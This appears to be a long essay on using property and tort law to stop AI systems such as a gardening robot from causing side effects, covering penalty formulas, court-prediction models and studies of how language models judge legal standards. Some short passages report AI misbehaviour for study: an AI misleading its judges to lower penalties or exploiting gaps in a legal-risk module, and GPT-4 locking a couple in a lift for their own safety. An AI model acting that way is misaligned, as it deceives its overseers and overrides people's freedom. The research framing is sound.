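A post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market gives the usual account, in which property rules suit cases where the value is hard to set in advance and the parties can easily bargain, while liability rules suit cases where the value is clearer but bargaining is difficult. The lawn fits a property rule because its one owner is next door and knows best what her privacy is worth to her. A liability rule fits the noise better, since it may reach forty households and the robot cannot negotiate with each of them before it starts the hedge trimmer. In a storm or a fire there is no time to negotiate, and in Vincent the dock owner lost his veto but kept his right to payment.

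An AI needs to know how the law protects each right, as well as who owns what. If it treated compensation as a substitute for consent in every case, it could override anyone's refusal by paying, and a wealthy firm's AI could do so most often. But it could hardly start an engine if it needed permission from everyone affected by the noise and fumes.

### "Keep off"

Merrill and Smith give the main argument that strangers can follow property law without knowing much. A contract binds a few people, who can study its terms, but a property right binds everyone, including people who have never met the owner. Complicated property rights would therefore burden a huge number of strangers. They argue that this is why the law attaches the duty to the thing itself. Someone who comes across a fenced field or a parked car knows not to enter, use or take it, even if they have no idea who owns it.

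The law also allows only a limited number of forms of ownership. Two people can put almost any term into a contract, but they usually cannot create a new kind of property that strangers must recognise. The robot therefore does not have to check whether the neighbour's vase carries a special right that its owner invented.

This simple boundary only roughly matches what people care about. *Property as the Law of Things* (Smith, 2012) argues that people have no interest in exclusion for its own sake, and that the right to exclude serves their interest in using things. On this view, the law forbids many harmless crossings because one clear line is easier to apply than a list of good and bad reasons for crossing it. An AI that obeyed the line would avoid some effects that nobody minds. In a case of deliberate trespass, however, the Wisconsin court treated the loss of the right to exclude as a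 harm in itself.

Merrill and Smith also discuss legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of cattle farming in Shasta County, California. In some parts of the county, the law made ranchers pay when their cattle strayed and damaged crops. In other parts, it left it to farmers to fence the cattle out. Residents ignored the difference and held the cattle's owner responsible everywhere. Merrill and Smith's explanation is that one norm for the whole county, matching the general duty to keep off other people's land, was easier for everyone to know.

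The study supports their claim that people find "keep off" an easy rule to share. It fits less well with the idea that law records what a society rejects, because in part of the county the written law differed from the rule residents followed.

Sarnoff (2024), in *The Information Costs of Exclusion*, accepts that the rule "keep off" is easy to learn but argues that it can be hard to apply. People learn the rule once but have to apply it every time they act. To do so, they need to know where the boundary is and what the owner has agreed to, which is a fact about the owner's mind.

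Sarnoff argues that where such facts are hard to find out, the law often uses a different test. Under an old maxim, a landowner owned the space above the land, so a pilot would have needed permission from every landowner below. The law now relies on facts that the pilot knows, such as altitude. Similarly, a builder can easily follow a zoning rule about a building's height but may struggle to predict whether the building will become a nuisance. Sarnoff also defends decisions by the Supreme Court of New Jersey that limit owners' power to exclude people from places open to the public. In one, the court held that a casino could not exclude gamblers for counting cards.

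His objection probably matters more for machines than for people. A developer can copy what one robot has learned into thousands of others, so a simple rule saves less learning than it does among humans. But each robot still has to find the boundary of each garden and work out whether a neighbour's wave was permission to enter. Rules based on what a robot can measure, such as limits on decibels and working hours, would make noise easier to handle than the law of nuisance does.

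Schroeder and Carlson (2025), in *Property and Information*, criticise the information theory for a different reason. They call it "at best incomplete" because property also gives owners powers, including the power to sell. They think the theory explains how an owner keeps a thing but cannot explain markets. This means that what the robot may do can change while the garden looks the same. The neighbour may allow the short cut today and forbid it tomorrow, or sell the vase to the client. "Keep off" is a good default for a stranger, but an AI that buys, sells or carries out errands also has to keep track of changes in permission and ownership.

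### The filter as a formula

The five questions can be turned into a penalty that resembles an impact measure. The following formula is an illustration, not an established method:

total reward = r − Σᵢ wᵢ · tᵢ · (1 − cᵢ)

where:

- r is the reward for the task;
- i stands for each person whose rights the action might affect, and Σ adds up the penalties for all of them;
- tᵢ is 1 if the action interferes with a protected interest of person i, and 0 if it does not;
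- cᵢ is 1 if person i has given valid consent, and 0 if not;
- wᵢ is the weight of the interference. Under a property rule it is so large that no ordinary task could outweigh it. Under a liability rule it is the amount the firm would have to pay.

Suppose that clearing the garden earns 10 points and that going around the neighbour's lawn loses 2 points for the extra time. A point is worth a dollar. Going around then scores 10 − 2 = 8. If the weight for trespass is 1,000, crossing without permission scores 10 − 1,000 = −990. With the neighbour's permission, the penalty disappears and crossing scores 10.

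If the designer sets the weight at $1, the nominal damages in the Jacques' case, crossing without permission scores 9, so the robot trespasses. The Wisconsin judges feared that companies would make this calculation.

The robot will often be unsure whether the neighbour consents, and cᵢ can then stand for the probability that she does. If that probability is 95%, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points, so crossing scores −40. Crossing beats going around only if the chance that she objects is below 0.2%. The robot does better to ask her first, unless asking takes longer than the detour.

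The table compares this filter with a later kind of impact measure, which compares each action with doing nothing and penalises changes that are hard to reverse.

| What the robot does | Impact measure | Property law |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts down the client's brambles | Penalty, because they take years to regrow | No wrong: the client asked for it |
| Breaks the client's vase | Penalty | Wrong unless the client agreed |
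| Breaks the neighbour's vase | Same penalty | Wrong unless the neighbour agreed |
| Crosses the neighbour's lawn | Little or no penalty | Trespass unless the neighbour agreed |
| Makes noise | Little or no penalty, because quiet returns | Nuisance if unreasonable |
| Takes trade from a rival | Penalty if his business closes for good | No wrong |
| Breaks a window to save a child | Penalty for the window, and in some versions for the rescue | Permitted, though the firm may owe the cost |

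The legal filter has the advantage of needing no baseline for the whole world. The robot has to identify the things it is about to affect and find out whose they are, but it does not have to predict what the street would have looked like if it had stayed in its van. Anyone working out damages still needs a smaller baseline, namely the vase's earlier condition and whether it would have broken anyway.

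Consent is also built into the legal filter. Almost all the changes involved in clearing a garden are hard to reverse, so an impact measure penalises the robot for doing its job. Under the legal filter, the client's request removes that penalty but the law still protects the neighbour.

The filter also avoids clinginess. If the neighbour digs up her own lawn, the robot has not interfered with anyone's rights, so it would not avoid a penalty by stopping her. If it locked her out of her shed to preserve the lawn, it would interfere with her property.

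The formula depends on values that somebody has to supply. For a vase, tᵢ is fairly easy to determine, but for noise, choosing tᵢ amounts to deciding what is reasonable. The weight can also be wrong. If the neighbour's vase was the last thing her mother gave her, a court that awards its market price will undervalue it, and so will a robot that uses the court's figure.

Property law does not cover some serious effects. A person's body is not property, so the rule against running over the neighbour's foot has to come from other parts of tort law. The hedgehog in the brambles belongs to nobody, so no owner can object if the robot harms it.

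The filter also only discourages actions and gives the robot no reason to help. In the fire, necessity lowers the penalty for breaking the window from a prohibitive one to the price of the glass, but the robot would still get no reward for breaking it, because it is rewarded only for clearing the garden. American common law generally puts no duty on a bystander to rescue a stranger, so a robot that kept trimming the hedge while the house burned would receive no penalty.

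## How could an AI learn the boundaries from legal text?

A filter based on property law needs estimates of the legal risk of each action. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that a machine-learning model should produce these estimates by predicting how a court would rule on the action. They did not build the system and present it as a starting point for technical work, but the design is detailed enough to test with numbers.

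### From a predicted ruling to a penalty

Judges would rule on only a small minority of an AI's actions, and the AI would rely on the model's prediction for the rest. A ruling usually depends on which rights are relevant, whether the behaviour interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference.

For the gardening robot, the design would work like this:

1. The robot drafts a plan, such as felling a dead tree towards the neighbour's fence.
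2. A risk model receives the plan and its context, such as the wind and the position of the fence.
3. The model estimates how likely the plan is to violate somebody's rights and how serious the violation would be, and combines the two into an expected penalty.
4. If the risk is above a fixed threshold, the robot drops the plan.
5. If the risk is below the threshold, the robot subtracts the expected penalty from the plan's reward and compares the result with its other plans.

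The threshold has to be above zero, because nearly every action carries a tiny risk and the robot would otherwise never move. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that people accept such risks from other machines. In the United States in 2018, there were about 1.3 road deaths per 10,000 registered vehicles.

They set the size of the penalty with a short formula:

penalty for a violation = −Rmax / p

where:

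- Rmax is the most reward the AI could ever earn from its task;
- p is the highest risk of a violation that the designer will tolerate.

If Rmax is 100 and p is 1%, the penalty for a violation is 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 points. The table applies this to three ways of dealing with the tree.

| Plan | Task reward | Risk of a violation | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell the tree in one piece | 100 | 2% | 200 | −100 |
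| Take it down in sections | 90 | 0.5% | 50 | 40 |
| Leave the tree and clear the rest | 30 | 0% | 0 | 30 |

Felling the tree in one piece can never be worthwhile. At any risk above 1%, the expected penalty is more than the 100 points a perfect job would earn, so the robot does better by standing still. A risk of 0.5% is sometimes worth taking. In this case the robot takes the tree down in sections, but it would leave the tree alone if doing so earned 60 points.

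Bajgar and Horenovsky describe p as the probability with which the AI should respect the right. The formula does not work if p means that. With p at 99%, a violation would subtract only 101 points, and the robot would accept a plan that was 90% likely to violate someone's rights if completing the task added 95 points.

A designer could also choose a different p for each kind of harm. If the tolerated risk of killing someone is one in a million, the penalty for a death is 100 million points. This fits their requirement that the penalty rise with severity, so that a risk of cutting off somebody's little finger carries a smaller penalty than an equal risk of killing them.

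### Small risks add up

Suppose the robot takes 1,000 actions, each worth more than 50 points and each with a 0.5% risk of a violation. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the expected penalty per action is 50 points, so every action is worth taking. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the expected number of violations is five.

Applying the formula to the whole job fixes this. Bajgar and Horenovsky define Rmax as the maximum return, which in reinforcement learning means the total reward over time. If each of the 1,000 actions can earn up to 100 points, Rmax is 100,000 and the penalty for a violation is 10 million points. An action with a 0.5% risk then has an expected penalty of 50,000 points, far more than it can earn. A 100-point action is worth taking only if its risk is no more than 0.001%, and 1,000 such risks add up to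 about 1%.

Someone still has to decide what counts as the whole job. If a firm sends out 1,000 robots, each with a 1% total risk of a violation, and their mistakes are independent, at least one violation is almost certain. But their mistakes may not be independent, because copies of one model share its errors. If the model misclassifies a certain kind of hedge as the client's, every robot that meets such a hedge may cut it down.

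The arithmetic also depends on accurate probabilities. Bajgar and Horenovsky want the model to be well calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the plans it rates at 1% risk would be a violation. Checking this takes many labelled examples. To be 95% confident that a type of plan violates rights less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 random examples with no violations. For a limit of 0.001%, the tester needs about 300,000.

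### Stopping the task from outweighing the penalty

The formula works only if the task reward has a maximum, because otherwise a large enough reward would outweigh any fixed penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest capping the reward, but they found a difficulty with this.

Their example is an AI whose owner wants as many happy descendants as possible. The designer could compress the scale so that 100 descendants score 90 points and 1,000 score 99. This keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes how the AI chooses between gambles. The owner might prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100. On the compressed scale, the first gamble averages about 25 points and the second 45, so the AI would choose the second, against its owner's wishes.

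They also warn against training an AI for its task alone and then adding a separate module that blocks illegal plans, because the rest of the system would benefit from finding illegal plans that the module missed. They would instead train the AI on the task reward and the penalty together. This reduces the conflict, but an AI could still find plans that the risk model wrongly rates as safe.

A capable AI could also lower its penalties by misleading the judges, which Bajgar and Horenovsky consider one of the main open problems. They suggest letting the tribunal revise a penalty years later, when it has better tools and can see the long-term effects. They also sketch a scheme in which the AI predicts a plan's consequences and a random draw decides whether it may carry the plan out. If the plan goes ahead, people check the prediction against what happened. Otherwise, a later tribunal judges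 the plan from the description, and the AI has had no chance to influence that tribunal by acting.

When the model's output is uncertain, the AI should prefer plans that people have approved before, ask a human, or do nothing where that is safe. It could also follow the strictest plausible reading of the law. Such caution mostly slows the gardening robot down, but it is dangerous for the AI driver to do nothing on a winding road.

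### What the model would learn from

Bajgar and Horenovsky list several sources besides court decisions. The table applies the main ones to the robot.

| Source | What the robot could learn | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Case law | Which conduct courts have found unlawful, and sometimes the penalty | Few cases involve AI, and old decisions reflect the biases of their time |
| Statutes and regulations | General prohibitions, which developers can update when the law changes | Too abstract without examples |
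| Human feedback | Whether its own plans are acceptable | Takes a lot of human time |
| Observed behaviour | What people avoid, such as walking through flower beds | People also avoid things for their own convenience |
| Hand-written constraints | Simple limits, such as a minimum distance from people | Capture only part of a right |

The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments. Even so, Bajgar and Horenovsky expect private companies to supply most of the training material under strict regulation, much as a firm asks its own lawyers whether a plan is legal. The AI would therefore learn mostly from paid experts' predictions of what a court would decide. If its sources conflict, it should ask for advice or not act.

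Another problem is that a court receives a description in words, while a robot has camera images and motor commands. Developers could train a risk model directly on one robot's internal signals, but they would have to repeat the work for every new type of machine. If they first translated each robot's plans into words, many machines could share one model. This is easier for agents based on language models, because they can already write out their plans. The description still has to be complete. A plan to "clear the terrace" doesn't mention the vase, so the risk model can't take it into account.

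### Court opinions as training data

Nay (2023) tested part of this in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* by checking whether language models could predict how courts judge fiduciaries in real cases. Fiduciaries are people, such as trustees and investment advisers, who must act in their clients' interests. This duty is a standard rather than a rule.

For people, rules are usually hard to write but easy to follow, while standards are harder to follow because people can't be sure what a court will find reasonable. Nay argues that AI reverses this, because training a model to understand a standard takes a lot of work, but the model can then easily apply it to new situations. He also doubts that rules are as definite as they look. In an experiment he cites, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits, and the programs issued significantly different numbers and types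 of citations for the same driving data.

Nay took more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and selected the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model converted each opinion into a series of steps. Each step had a situation, an action and a "legal reward", which recorded whether the court viewed the action positively, viewed it negatively or was unsure. After filtering out poor results, he had just over 500 opinions with a median of seven steps each.

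He then had models predict the reward from the situation and the action, using only steps where the correct answer was positive or negative. Always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. A small model from 2020 scored 27%, and two larger models from 2022 scored 73% and 78%. When the best model's reported confidence was above 50%, its accuracy rose to 81%.

This was an early result, and the labels are its weakest part. The model that scored 78% had also produced the labels, and Nay's team of paralegals had not finished checking them. His sample case, about a bank's retirement plan, includes several negative rewards for conduct that the plaintiffs had only alleged. A judge who lets a lawsuit continue has not found the allegations true, so an AI could learn to treat conduct as unlawful when no court had ruled that it was.

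The test is also weak evidence about side effects on strangers. A fiduciary's duty protects the client, whereas the neighbour with the vase would rely on trespass, nuisance or negligence. Applying the penalty formula also requires telling a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, and 81% accuracy is far from enough for that. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report much better results from newer models on legal tests, but a more capable model will also learn wrong labels more faithfully.

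### What a court file leaves out

Court documents describe facts that people have already sorted for a ruling. A judgment might state that the defendant's machine crossed the claimant's lawn without permission. Before the judge wrote that, somebody had worked out where the boundary was, who owned the lawn and whether the owner had agreed. These are the things a robot most needs to find out, and it has only an image of some grass and a low hedge.

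The sorting is also biased. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that each side's lawyers present the facts that help their client, that some legal teams are stronger than others, and that a court's account of the facts often leans towards the outcome it has chosen. Critics objected that an early system for predicting the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights used documents that the court had released together with the decisions. A robot has to judge its plan before anyone has written such a document. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that the AI could draft both the prosecution's and the defence's case for each plan, which might at least reveal facts that count against the plan.

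According to O'Keefe and colleagues, judges also often intentionally omit parts of their reasoning from their opinions. Two judges who state the same reason for a decision might still disagree about the next case. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) identifies choosing the applicable rule and applying it to the facts as the most challenging phases of judging. Unstated reasons would matter most in these phases. Whether an AI could fill such gaps without already understanding human values is a separate question.

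### The disputes that reach a judge

Most disputes never produce a judgment, and the ones that do are probably not typical. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, gave the standard explanation. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), set it out step by step. In this model, the two sides go to trial if

A − B > (C − S) / J

where:

- A is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win;
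- B is the defendant's estimate of the same chance;
- C is what a trial would cost both sides together;
- S is what a settlement would cost them to arrange;
- J is the amount of damages at stake.

Suppose $10,000 is at stake and a trial costs $2,000 more than a settlement. The two sides will go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. In Klerman and Lee's example of a close case, the plaintiff estimates 50% and the defendant, who reads the facts somewhat differently, estimates 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. In a clear case, the same difference in how they read the facts produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of only about 2 points, so they settle.

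A made-up example shows how this could mislead an AI. There are 1,000 disputes about people crossing lawns. In 900 of them the trespass is obvious, and the parties settle. The other 100 are close, and the crossing is unlawful in half of them. If 50 of the close disputes go to trial and owners win 25, owners win half the trials, although the crossing was unlawful in 95% of all the disputes. An AI that used that win rate to estimate the risk of crossing a lawn would be badly wrong.

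Close cases are still useful for learning where the boundary is, since they fall on both sides of it. Their main defect is that they do not show how common violations are among ordinary actions, and the penalty formula depends on that probability. Developers would have to add many examples so obvious that nobody would litigate them.

Klerman and Lee conclude that a large body of research confirms Priest and Klein's general point that litigated disputes are not a random sample. They find much less support for the article's better-known prediction that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th-Century Disputes for Litigation*, compared settled and litigated cases directly, using English records from a time when juries gave verdicts even in settled cases. The results fitted Priest and Klein's model, but also some rival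 models.

Data from New York point the other way. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, found that 84% of cases settled, but the average payment was almost the same whether a case settled or went to judgment. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) suggests that selection effects may be small or absent, but shows that models with selection can also explain the data. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that selection is only partial, so researchers may still be able to draw valid conclusions from the share of trials that plaintiffs win.

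Comparisons of trials with settlements also miss people who never complain. Studies of medical malpractice and defective products in the United States have found that fewer than a tenth of victims take legal action. Few neighbours would sue over a broken flowerpot, so court records contain very little about such small harms, which are the typical side effects of a household robot.

### Where people ignore the written law

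Neighbours may also settle matters by custom instead of law. In Shasta County, Ellickson found that residents held the owners of stray cattle responsible even in areas where the law did not. An AI that learned from the county's written rules would conclude that nobody in those areas minded if cattle ate a neighbour's crops. Court records would not correct the mistake, because people who settle by custom leave few records. This is a counterexample to claim 1, that law records which impacts a society rejects.

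The study is only limited evidence against the claim, though. An AI that had learned the general duty to keep off other people's land would have predicted the residents' views better than one that knew the local rule. The study also covers a rural community whose members had to keep living beside each other, so it does not show how often law and custom differ in a city or among strangers.

The study weakens the case for training on legal text alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI to learn from culture as well as law, and Bajgar and Horenovsky include observed behaviour among their sources. If law and custom differ, the cautious choice is to follow whichever is stricter, which in Shasta County would have meant keeping the cattle in.

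General text may already contain some of what legal sources lack. O'Keefe and colleagues describe research on how people decide whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Jurors give much more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, although most legal scholars favour the opposite weighting. Language models showed the same tendency as jurors. An AI trained only on legal scholarship might have learned the scholars' view instead.

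### Whose bicycle is it?

A robot with perfect knowledge of law and custom would still not know who owns the bicycle leaning against the client's wall, or whether the owner would mind if the robot moved it. Some countries keep good land registers, but there is usually no register of bicycles, mugs or garden tools. A robot has to learn these facts from the people around it.

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system to do this. They observed that a person who tells a robot "Don't, that's Casey's!" conveys several things at once: that the mug belongs to Casey, that the robot must not pick it up, and that the reason is Casey's ownership. Their system stored each kind of information separately:

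- general norms, such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns";
- permissions and prohibitions for particular objects;
- the probability that each person owns each object.

The robot learned norms from examples. If people stopped it from throwing away several owned objects but let it discard unowned ones, it looked for a rule that fitted both cases. It also accepted rules that people stated directly, and narrowed any that conflicted with earlier examples. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!", for example, may only mean while they're using it.

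To guess who owned an object, the robot used its position, its colour and how recently each person had handled it. It then updated the guess with Bayes' rule whenever somebody corrected it:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a mug is Casey's. Its rules forbid throwing away anything of Casey's and, for unrelated reasons, 20% of other objects. The chance that the rules forbid throwing the mug away is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If somebody tells the robot not to throw it away, the chance that it is Casey's rises to 0.3 / 0.44, or about 68%.

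Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each. With full ownership information and a permission or prohibition for every block, the system learned rules that were 99.5% accurate. With information on only a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, accuracy fell to 76.1%. A system that treated everything as allowed scored 58.3%. When the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and started with no information about the norms or the owners, it averaged 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing.

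The simulation suited the method better than a shared kitchen would, because each person's blocks lay close together and their owner handled them most often. Tan and colleagues also acknowledged that their robot could not represent borrowing or resolve conflicts between norms, and that it learned only rules for its own actions.

Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. After one user said "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot left his other red objects alone and later refused a second user's order to throw one of them away. When the second user claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot threw it away. They present this as flexibility, but it means that anyone willing to lie could have had the robot throw away somebody else's property. A court would have asked for evidence, such as a receipt or proof of who had been using the object.

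A present-day language model would not need the blocks to learn that people object to losing their belongings, because it has read about this many times. But it still lacks particular facts, such as who owns a given file. In 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask before any destructive step, which partly solves this problem because a user can often say whose file it is. But their labels describe what a tool does, not whose property it affects. If a user gives an agent permission to delete a colleague's file, the colleague still has not consented.

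## Can an AI interpret the law without first learning human values?

An AI that knows who owns everything in a garden must still interpret the law. Claim 2, that law is a simpler record than people's full values, is of little use if the AI must learn most of those values first. Legal philosophers debated a closely related question long before AI.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A reader needs little beyond the rule's language to settle a core case, but a judge deciding a case in the penumbra has to ask what the rule ought to cover.

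The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it will not run anyone over or disturb the peace, so it is doubtful that the rule forbids it.

Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off at 3 a.m., sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger broke the law as written, although lawmakers were presumably thinking of people like the man with the pillow.

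An AI therefore can't use a dictionary to separate the easy cases from the hard ones, but it may not need a complete theory of human values either. To understand the memorial, it has to know why vehicles are a nuisance in parks and why towns honour their dead, but not whether people would rather have a park or a hospital.

### Where property law relies on standards

A legislature can avoid some of these problems by writing precise rules, such as a speed limit, but much of property law and the tort law around it relies on standards instead. The gardening robot, for example, has to judge what counts as reasonable care and reasonable noise. In much of the United States, a person who owns land beside a river may make only reasonable use of the water. A landlord may have to give reasonable notice before entering a flat.

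Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, explain why nobody can settle such questions just by counting what people usually do. A reasonable time for a shop to clean up a spill depends partly on how long shops usually take and partly on how long they should take. The paper builds on research by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who found that the amount people call reasonable tends to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. The ideal is a value judgement, so an AI that applies a standard cannot avoid values altogether.

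### The objection that nothing is saved

Some participants in online debates about AI alignment object that if reading the law in its spirit requires knowing what people care about, learning the law may be no easier than learning their values. They regard the two tasks as basically the same computation, with the same unsolved research problems. They add that human rules work because the people who follow them share unwritten habits and limits.

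Legal theory offers the objection some support. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges in hard cases must look for the reading that shows the law in its best moral light. On that view, nobody can say what the law is in such cases without moral judgement. Kolt and colleagues include Dworkin's approach among the methods that AI designers could borrow, but they think current systems cannot yet do the moral reasoning it requires.

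Gillian Hadfield also argued in a 2020 talk that "rules are incomplete", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* A red light means stop, but someone who sees many drivers ignore it on empty streets at night may conclude that people accept this. Hadfield infers that developers cannot simply embed values in a machine as rules. She also points out that courts and other institutions can resolve the ambiguity, so an AI need not rely only on its own judgement.

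An AI can do harm if it interprets a rule by its purpose but has a poor sense of proportion. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. A passenger told the model that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple then asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It acted on the law's purpose of protecting people but gave too little weight to their freedom.

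### Predicting the judge

In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law as a prediction of what the courts will do. He advised his audience to look at it like a bad man who cares only about what will happen to him. The bad man doesn't have to share the judge's values to avoid prison. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggest that a law-following AI might decide whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. Bajgar and Horenovsky's risk model also works this way.

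On Holmes's view, an AI doesn't need to share judges' values, but it may still need to know them. To predict a ruling on the memorial, it has to know that a judge is likely to care about honouring the dead. Sometimes a much cruder model is enough. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. Such a model doesn't have to represent any view about liberty or public safety. But judges make bail decisions constantly and from similar information, while few courts have ever considered a case like that of a truck displayed as a memorial.

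Hart later objected that Holmes's theory does not describe what judges do. A judge deciding a case treats the rule as a reason to decide one way, rather than predicting her own decision. This is not a serious problem for an AI that works under human courts, but it would become one if AI systems replaced the judges, because each system would then be predicting the decisions of other systems that were also making predictions.

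Most questions are also much easier than the memorial. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) uses the judge Benjamin Cardozo's division of cases into three kinds: those where both the law and its application are plain, those where the rule is certain but its application is doubtful, and a small remainder where the law itself could go either way. According to the article, language models will handle plain cases and learn standards from decided cases, much as lawyers do. It also claims that judges can impose their values only when they reverse a precedent.

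That last claim is too strong, because a judge who decides how much noise is reasonable makes a value judgement without reversing anything. Still, earlier decisions leave her less to decide. A robot probably also meets a larger share of clear cases than a court does, since people tend to settle obvious disputes before they reach court. For example, a robot doesn't need moral philosophy to know that it may not take the neighbour's lawnmower.

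### Do language models judge as people do?

Several recent experiments compare language models with ordinary people on these matters. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) used four rules, including Hart's rule about vehicles and a restaurant's ban on dogs that was meant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A guest with a well-trained guide dog violates the wording of the ban but not its purpose, while a guest with a naughty pet monkey violates only the purpose.

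In their first experiment, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. Some judged cases from a published study, and others judged new cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The rule's wording and purpose both influenced every model's ratings. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases, and so did the models, which the researchers had not expected.

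Nunes and colleagues repeated the test with four newer models and varied the instructions and the answer scale. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, and the correlation was never below 0.775. The models' answers varied less than people's.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three earlier experiments on ordinary people's legal judgements, using nearly 10,000 answers from language models. He gave many of the models a short biography of a person to play and started a fresh session for each case so that one answer could not influence the next. The table shows the results of two of the experiments for the models with biographies.

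| Judgement | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra negligence for skipping a precaution when 90% of people take it and not 10% (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Extra negligence when the skipped precaution was worth its cost (21-point scale) | 1.1, possibly chance | 4.41 |
| Consent after a lie about what the product is (1–7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after a lie about reward points (1–7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |

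When judging negligence, the models again ranked the two factors as people do, but exaggerated the effect of both. An AI that has to decide how much care is enough needs to get the size of each effect right, as well as their order.

The results on consent matter more for property, because someone who enters with the owner's consent is a guest rather than a trespasser. In this experiment, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more when told that lie than when told the lie about the product. The models showed the same pattern but attributed much less consent to him in both cases.

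According to Arbel, the standard legal view is that a lie undermines consent more if it matters more to the victim, which is the opposite of how ordinary people judge consent. An AI that judges consent as they do could therefore predict a court's ruling wrongly.

Patel and colleagues studied reasonableness directly. They asked 500 people 25 questions about amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The researchers then asked 26 language models for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question. The distribution of the models' answers differed from people's on 23 of the 25 questions, but the gap was very large on only four.

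One question, which resembles a nuisance case, was how many loud events a year a football field near a quiet neighbourhood may hold. The models' answers varied less than people's but were not systematically higher or lower. Half of the models' answers were within two events of their median, while half of people's were within five of theirs.

Almost every model answered 24 hours to the question about the landlord's notice, while people's answers varied and tended to be higher. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes treat a standard as a rule. Doing so makes an AI predictable, but 24 hours is too long to wait if a pipe has burst and may be too short if the tenant is ill.

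Some of the differences also favoured governments and companies. The median reasonable time to detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days for the models and 10 for people. The median share of profits that a carmaker should spend on extra safety features was 5% for the models and 15% for people. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and their questions included almost no facts about the situation. But a similar bias could lead a company's robot to expect neighbours to put up with too much noise.

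All three studies used models trained on large amounts of general text, which reflects people's values as well as their laws. The studies therefore show that an AI can often recognise the purpose of a rule, but not that it could do so without learning values first. Even if the objection is correct, it may matter less than it once did, because general language models now learn much of this knowledge in training.

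### When readers of the same rule disagree

Courts use precedents, appeals and accepted methods of reading a text to limit how much interpretation depends on each judge's sense of what is right. He and colleagues tested whether similar methods could make AI more consistent. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, published in 2023 for its Claude models. Five other language models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the five models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations.

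The researchers measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y, and Σ adds up the terms for all the answers. If twelve interpreters give the same answer, D is 0. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0.41 if one of the twelve disagrees and 1 if they split evenly.

He and his colleagues then took twelve methods of interpretation from legal practice, such as keeping closely to the words or reading them broadly in light of their purpose. For the five rules with the most disagreement, telling all the models to use the same method generally made them more consistent, although the best method depended on the rule.

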